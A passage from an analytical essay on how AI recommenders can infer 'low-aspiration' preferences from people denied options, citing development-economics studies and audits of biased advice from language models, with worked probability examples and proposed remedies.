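A law in India produced records of this kind by reserving the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women from 1993. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages to compare villages where the leadership had never been reserved with villages that had a woman leader for two election cycles.

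In the villages with women leaders, the gap between aspirations for girls and for boys was 20% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents. The gender gap in educational attainment disappeared, and girls spent less time on household chores.

Beaman and colleagues found no sign that young women's job opportunities had changed, and concluded that the leaders mainly served as role models. If so, these girls came to want more while their options outside school stayed much the same, as we'd expect if wants depend partly on what people see others like them doing. A low-aspiration type fitted to girls in the other villages would then partly reflect the effect of living there.

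Because the villages were chosen at random, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of places that happened to elect women. But a woman leader may have changed other things besides the example she set, such as how the council treated girls' schooling. About two-thirds of the adolescents' gap also remained. The girls were at most 15, so the study can't show whether a woman who has adapted over decades would change as readily.

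### Why asking may not help

When an option is merely missing, the simplest remedy is to ask people whether they want it. Someone who values the course at 3 and can't enrol will say she'd like to go, just as most of the Seattle families said before the trial that they were willing to move. But if she has come to value the course at 0, she will truthfully say she isn't interested. Her answer will match the fitted type, but it isn't independent confirmation of that type, because both reflect the same adapted want.

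Genicot and Ray point out that someone whose aspiration has failed may not mention it when asked what her aspirations are, even though it explains her situation. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot when asked, and that the wording of a question affects their answers. They argue that designers of AI systems should therefore treat wants as changing over time, partly in response to the systems themselves, instead of fitting a system to what people want at one moment.

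The best-known argument that deprivation distorts what people report about themselves concerns health. Sen (2002), in *Health*, points out that Kerala, the Indian state with the highest literacy and longest lives, also had the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, with much worse medical care and schooling, had one of the lowest rates. Americans reported even more illness than people in Kerala. Sen argues that people with little education or medical care may take a treatable condition for a normal part of life.

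Studies of individuals point the other way. *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) found that Indians with no education reported more ill health than the most educated. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) found a similar pattern by social and economic status in a 2014 survey. So deprived people don't simply fail to notice that they are ill.

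A poor group could report more illness than a richer one and still leave far more of it unreported. If half of the poor group is ill and 60% of those people say so, the reported rate is 30%. If a fifth of the richer group is ill and 90% of those people say so, the reported rate is 18%.

In *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by asking 2,311 Indian adults to value the same descriptions of ill health. Each person said how many years of life they would give up to be perfectly healthy instead. Education and wealth did not clearly affect the answers, which counts against Sen's explanation. However, the state people lived in did affect them, and Sen's comparison was between states. I think self-reports deserve more trust than Sen's warning suggests, at least about health. But the participants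 were given descriptions to imagine, and someone who has stopped thinking about college has had no such prompt.

### Signs that a want has adapted

One sign that a lack of options has changed what people want is that their wants change after they see or try what they lacked. The village councils are one example, and cable television in India is another. *Policies and interventions to remove gender‐related barriers to girls' school participation* summarises a study by Jensen and Oster, which found that after cable reached villages in five Indian states, attitudes to women became more equal and fewer girls dropped out of school, with no such change for boys. Jensen and Oster found some evidence that seeing life outside the village was the reason. Villages did not get cable at random, so this is weaker evidence than the council study.

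But exposure can also create a new want. Researchers could check for this by showing the same films, or offering the same free trial classes, to people who could always have taken the course but rarely did. If their interest rises as much as that of people who never had access, the exposure is probably creating new interest in both groups. A much larger rise among those without access would suggest that they had adapted their wants to what was available, unless they had only learned facts the others already knew.

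Cases where people don't change are harder to interpret. Dalton and colleagues describe an experiment in rural Ethiopia in which randomly chosen people watched documentaries about others from similar communities who had succeeded in farming or small business. Six months later, aspirations and assets had risen only among people who had started with above-median assets, aspirations or both. The rest may have been content with their lives, or too poor for the example to help. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by showing people the example and also giving them the means to follow it.

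The other sign is what people say on reflection once they have a real alternative to compare. If a woman attends the course for a term, understands that the old rule may have shaped her lack of interest, and still prefers her job, we should treat that preference as her own. If she stays and wishes she had gone years ago, her earlier lack of interest was a poor guide to what she would want with the option open. We would learn much less by asking her before that term, because she would be comparing the life she knows with one she stopped imagining long ago.

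## What happens when a system uses a low-aspiration type

A woman moves to the town with the training course and signs up for an assistant that recommends what to do each year. The assistant uses two reward types fitted to earlier residents, with half of the residents in each. In both types, the reward is 1 for the local job and 2 for the distant job. The reward for the course is −3 in the low-aspiration type and 3 in the other. The assistant observes her for two years before recommending anything, and she takes a job in both years.

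Someone in the low-aspiration type takes a job two years running 99% of the time, and someone with all three options does so 11% of the time. Under the rule for newcomers that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues proposed, the probability that she belongs to the low-aspiration type is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.11} \approx 90\%$$

and her averaged reward for the course is $0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 3 = -2.4$. The assistant therefore ranks the course last, although she values it at 3, like everyone else in the town.

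The 90% is about right as the probability that the college won't admit her. If half of all newcomers can't get in, they make up about 90% of those who take a job twice. The assistant is mistaken about what these people want. The mistake does no harm to that 90% until the college drops its entry rule, but the other 10% could take the course now.

### Fewer offers, fewer contrary choices

Suppose the newcomer is one of those who could take the course. The assistant lists two options a year, and she picks one. This time her list contains only the two jobs, so she takes a job again. If the assistant counts this as a third decision against the course, the probability that she is the low-aspiration type rises to 96%. After five jobs it is 99.6%, even though the course was missing from her list in three of those five years.

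One enrolment would have corrected the error. People with all three options take the course 136 times as often as the model predicts for the low-aspiration type, so if she had enrolled in the third year, the probability that she was that type would have dropped from 90% to 6%, and the course would have moved to the top of her list. But the assistant's list leaves the course out, so she would have to hear about it elsewhere, such as from a friend. The error therefore lasts longest for people who rely most on the assistant.

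If the assistant recorded which options it showed her, it would not grow more confident about her type. Both types choose the two jobs in the same proportions, so her choice between the jobs is no evidence about her type, and the probability would stay at 90%. That is still high enough for the assistant to keep the course off the list every year.

The damage also depends on when the assistant starts making recommendations. With a two-year wait, 11% of the newcomers who could take the course lose it from their lists, compared with 33% with a one-year wait. If the assistant starts on the first day, all of them lose it, because the average of 3 and −3 is 0, which is less than the value of either job.

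If the developers later refit the model to these records, the newcomers whose lists no longer included the course will look like people who never wanted it. With the two-year wait, the low-aspiration type's share of newcomers would rise from 50% to 56%, so the next newcomer would start with a higher probability of being assigned to that type.

### Scoring the system with its own rewards

An evaluation that uses the fitted rewards will not detect the newcomer's loss. The assistant recommends the distant job and she takes it. No option scores higher under the low-aspiration type's rewards, so her measured loss is 0, although by her own values she lost 1. The assistant's predictions also look very accurate, because it predicted that she would take a job and she did.

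The evaluation would even count an improvement as a failure. Suppose an engineer tests a version that lists the course, and the newcomer enrols. Under the rewards fitted before the test, her previous option is worth 2 and the course is worth −2.4, so the evaluation would record a loss of 4.4 although she has gained 1.

Developers could score the system by what people click on or apply for instead, but behaviour is an imperfect measure of benefit too. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, studied this problem with the French public employment service. In their model, a vacancy has a value to the job seeker, $U$, and a probability $p$ that an application succeeds. Applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so a job seeker applies only if the job is worth enough to make up for both:

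$$\Delta = U - \Big(\text{constant} + \frac{c}{p}\Big) \qquad\qquad \Gamma = p\,\sigma \log\!\big(1 + e^{\Delta/\sigma}\big)$$

$c$ combines the costs of applying and of rejection, $\Delta$ is the surplus that makes an application worthwhile, and $\sigma$ sets how much individual tastes vary. $\Gamma$ is the expected benefit of showing someone the vacancy. If $c$ is 0.1, a job with a 5% chance of success ($p$) must be worth 1.8 more than a job with a 50% chance before the same person will apply. A learner that ignores $p$ would mistake that person's reluctance for dislike of the job.

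An application shows that the expected gain was above zero, but not how large it was. Ranking vacancies by how often people apply therefore doesn't generally put the most beneficial ones first. Ranking them by value alone or by chance of success alone doesn't either, and those two rankings can differ greatly. The vacancy that best matched a job seeker's stated criteria came, on average, 4,403rd in a ranking based on predicted hires.

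Bied and colleagues compared several ways of ranking vacancies in two randomised experiments, with 18,947 and 30,973 job seekers. Rankings based on both what people wanted and what they could get did better than rankings based mainly on one. But a ranking based on predicted applications came fairly close to the best one by their measure of benefit, so scoring by behaviour isn't always much worse.

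Their result is less reassuring for options that people have stopped considering. The formula equals $p$ times a quantity that depends only on the probability of applying, and that quantity is close to zero when almost nobody applies. If a group never applied for a kind of job because it was closed to them, a score fitted to their old applications will stay low after the job opens up.

### Comparing the losses

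To compare the assistant with the alternatives, we use the softmax formula for the value of a state to calculate what a list is worth to the person choosing from it. A list of the two jobs is worth $\log(e^1 + e^2) = 2.31$. A list of the distant job and the course is worth 3.31 to someone who wants the course and can take it, 2.01 to someone who values the course at −3, and 2.00 to someone who can't take it.

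A learner that pools everyone's data fits a reward of 1.6 for the course, because a third of the town takes it each year. It therefore lists the distant job and the course for everybody.

A third learner keeps "lacks the option" as a possible explanation. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that a newcomer can take the course and wants it, 25% that she can take it but dislikes it, and 25% that she wants it but can't take it. After she takes two jobs, these probabilities become 10%, 45% and 45%. While the college keeps its rule, the chance that the course is useful to her is only 10%, so the learner lists the two jobs. Once the college drops the rule, the chance is 55%, and the learner lists the course.

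| Learner | Her list under the entry rule | Her list after the rule goes | Loss after the rule goes, if she wants the course | Loss after the rule goes, if she dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reward types | Both jobs | Both jobs | 1.00 | 0 |
| Everyone pooled | Distant job, course | Distant job, course | 0 | 0.31 |
| "Lacks the option" kept open | Both jobs | Distant job, course | 0 | 0.31 |

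Pooling does well here partly by luck. If the assistant recommended only one option, the pooled learner would recommend the distant job to everyone, including people who have taken the course for years, while the two-type learner would correctly recommend the course to them. Half of the pooled learner's list is also useless to anyone the college still won't admit.

The third learner matches the two-type learner while the rule lasts and the pooled learner once the rule is gone. The course makes the list even if the learner initially attributes only about 15% of the records without it to a lack of access. But someone has to tell the learner that the rule has changed. Until then, it also fails the one newcomer in ten who could have taken the course all along.

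### What language models offer poorer users

Several studies have found that language models give poorer people less ambitious advice. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had six models play a school counsellor and answer multiple-choice questions about students. The descriptions were identical except for a label such as "low-income" or "affluent". When the models were given only the label, they rated low-income students' prospects after school 0.59 points lower than an unlabelled student's on a four-point scale, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher. Questions about college produced a similar gap.

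The average effect of a label about income or class fell from 0.31 to 0.08 when the description included details such as grades and attendance. The models varied a great deal. GPT-5.2 showed very little bias, and Grok 4.1 Fast showed the widest gap between rich and poor students.

This resembles the newcomer's problem, since an assistant with a short record of someone relies heavily on that person's group. But a model could produce the same ratings by repeating stereotypes from its training text, without estimating what anybody wants. Adamczyk and colleagues also can't say whether such ratings would harm real students.

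Language models show a similar pattern when they advise students directly. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models made-up student profiles and asked them to recommend universities for a master's degree. On a scale where 1 is the top of a world ranking, Mistral's recommendations averaged 0.96 for "high-class" students and 0.57 for "low-class" ones. The gap was about 0.1 for each of the other two models.

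Shailya and colleagues describe this as gatekeeping, because many universities offer scholarships. But the prompt included the student's financial background and a request for places with a good chance of acceptance. A model could produce the same recommendations by allowing for a tight budget or by treating poorer students as less able or less ambitious.

The evidence on pay concerns groups other than the poor. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), models mostly advised refugees to ask for lower salaries than expatriates applying for the same job. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent four models 80,000 queries that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns. Salary targets were $1,594 to $15,915 lower for women, depending on the model. The models also gave higher priority to parental leave and remote work for women, and to share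 options and relocation help for men. The prompts contained nothing about family or preferences, so the models were using names and pronouns to guess what people wanted. This is close to assigning people a reward type, although the study doesn't show how the models made those guesses.

Other studies found mixed results. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), four open models favoured low-income applicants when simulating college admissions. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues asked three models for advice in Spanish, using Chilean names associated with high or low social status. GPT-4o mini's career advice was more positive in tone for high-status names, while Qwen 2.5's was more so for low-status names.

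In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for financial advice and sent these to GPT-5.2. The model recommended that men put more money into shares than women. To find out why, the researchers randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third came from the label. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

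A similar test with income would show how much of the gap comes from poorer people asking for less, but not whether the model treats them as wanting less or as able to get less. Researchers could test that by telling the model that a grant will cover all the costs. If it then recommended the same universities to rich and poor students, the gap was probably due to their budgets. If the gap remained, it would reflect some other assumption about poorer students.

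Many of the respondents had saved little, but nearly all the simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice would have built up more than $10,000 by the age of 30, so its advice didn't simply reflect people's past behaviour either. There is decent evidence that some models offer some poorer users less, but these studies measure the advice without tracing it to a low-aspiration type.

### When offering more does harm

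Some people really don't want the course, and separate types protect them. A learner that assumes everyone shares the majority's tastes will keep recommending things these people have good reason to avoid. In Choi and Kim's highway test, putting drivers with different aims in the same group did far more damage than not grouping drivers at all.

How much harm a wrong presumption does depends on whether the assistant makes an offer or acts on someone's behalf. If the newcomer dislikes the course, listing it in place of the local job costs her 0.31. Enrolling her automatically would cost her 5, because she would get something worth −3 instead of the distant job. Let $q$ be the probability that she wants the course and can take it, and suppose that otherwise she dislikes it. Listing it is worthwhile if

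$$3.31q + 2.01(1-q) > 2.31, \quad \text{or } q > 23\%$$

and enrolling her is worthwhile only if

$$3q - 3(1-q) > 2, \quad \text{or } q > 83\%$$

The exact figures depend on the made-up rewards, but the gap between them is large because she can ignore a listed course. After the college drops its rule, the learner that allows for "lacks the option" estimates a 55% chance that she wants the course. That is easily high enough to justify offering it to her, but far too low to justify signing her up.

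Repeated offers can become pressure, though. A woman who is happy in her job and sees the course at the top of her list every year may reasonably conclude that somebody disapproves of her life. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken. He also asks how to decide what AI should value without some people imposing their views on others. A developer who decides that poorer users secretly want more education faces this second problem, especially since philosophers disagree about when deprivation is a reason to discount what someone wants.

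Respecting a real limit is also useful while it lasts. A newcomer the college won't admit gains nothing from seeing the course, and she may waste a month on an application. In the French data, the vacancies that best matched job seekers' stated criteria had a median 2% chance of success, compared with 6% for the vacancies with the best predicted chance of a hire. Showing people only what they say they want would lead to many rejections. Abeliuk and colleagues similarly argue that if language models gave everyone equivalent answers, they could remove differences that people's circumstances justify.

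### Remedies and what they cost

The most basic remedy is to store what people want separately from what they can get. The assistant would then record that the college won't admit the newcomer under its current rule and, separately, that nobody knows how much she values the course. When the rule changes, only the first entry needs to change. Bied and colleagues' model similarly separates a job's value from the chance of getting it. The drawback is that the assistant needs information about people's schooling, savings, health or immigration status, which many would rather keep private and which a landlord or employer could misuse.

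Storing tastes and constraints separately doesn't reveal the value of an option someone can't access, so the assistant should also be much less certain about options that people have never tried. With ordinary fitting, certainty instead increases as records from people without access accumulate. Almost everything in a large catalogue is untried, so an assistant that treated every untried option as promising would make far too many suggestions. It makes sense to start with options that are popular among similar people who have access to them.

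Occasional offers from outside a person's type can then supply the missing evidence. Suppose the assistant lists the course beside the distant job in one year out of ten, chosen at random. A newcomer who can take the course enrols 73% of the time when she sees it, so she would take about 14 years on average to enrol and correct the error. Listing it every other year would cut this to under three years. Someone who dislikes the course would be worse off by an average of 0.03 a year with the rarer offers and 0.15 with the more frequent ones.

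These offers can backfire if the assistant misreads a refusal. If the newcomer turns the course down once, the two-type learner raises the probability that she is the low-aspiration type from 90% to 97%. This update is reasonable if she could have enrolled, but if the college would have rejected her, her refusal isn't evidence that she dislikes the course.

Asking the newcomer what options she had is faster. Freedman and colleagues suggest that when someone's choice looks odd given the options a robot assumes they had, the robot could ask them whether those assumptions are right. They also suggest assuming that people had many options rather than few, which makes the worst errors in their simulations less likely. This second suggestion wouldn't help the newcomer, because the low-aspiration type arose from assuming that the course was open to people who couldn't take it.

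The question should separate wanting from access, as in "Would you take the course if the college admitted you and you could afford it?" Suppose people answer this correctly 80% of the time. A yes would raise the two-type learner's probability that she wants the course from 10% to 31%, which is high enough to list it but far too low to enrol her. Questions take time, and some people will find them intrusive. Someone who gave up on college long ago may also say no and mean it, so a no shouldn't remove the course permanently.

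Finally, the assistant should review its estimates when circumstances change. If the college drops its rule, or the newcomer earns the missing school certificate, the assistant should discard what it inferred from the years when the course was closed and offer the course again. This is more urgent for assistants that remember past conversations. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* warns that a detail such as being a refugee can influence later advice without the user repeating it. The assistant should therefore date any note that someone can't afford a course, and check it before relying on it a year later.

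An assistant can learn about a new college rule from public information, but it can detect a pay rise or a recovery from illness only by monitoring people's lives closely. A less intrusive assistant would show the newcomer which options it has stopped listing and let her restore them, although this works only if she checks those options.
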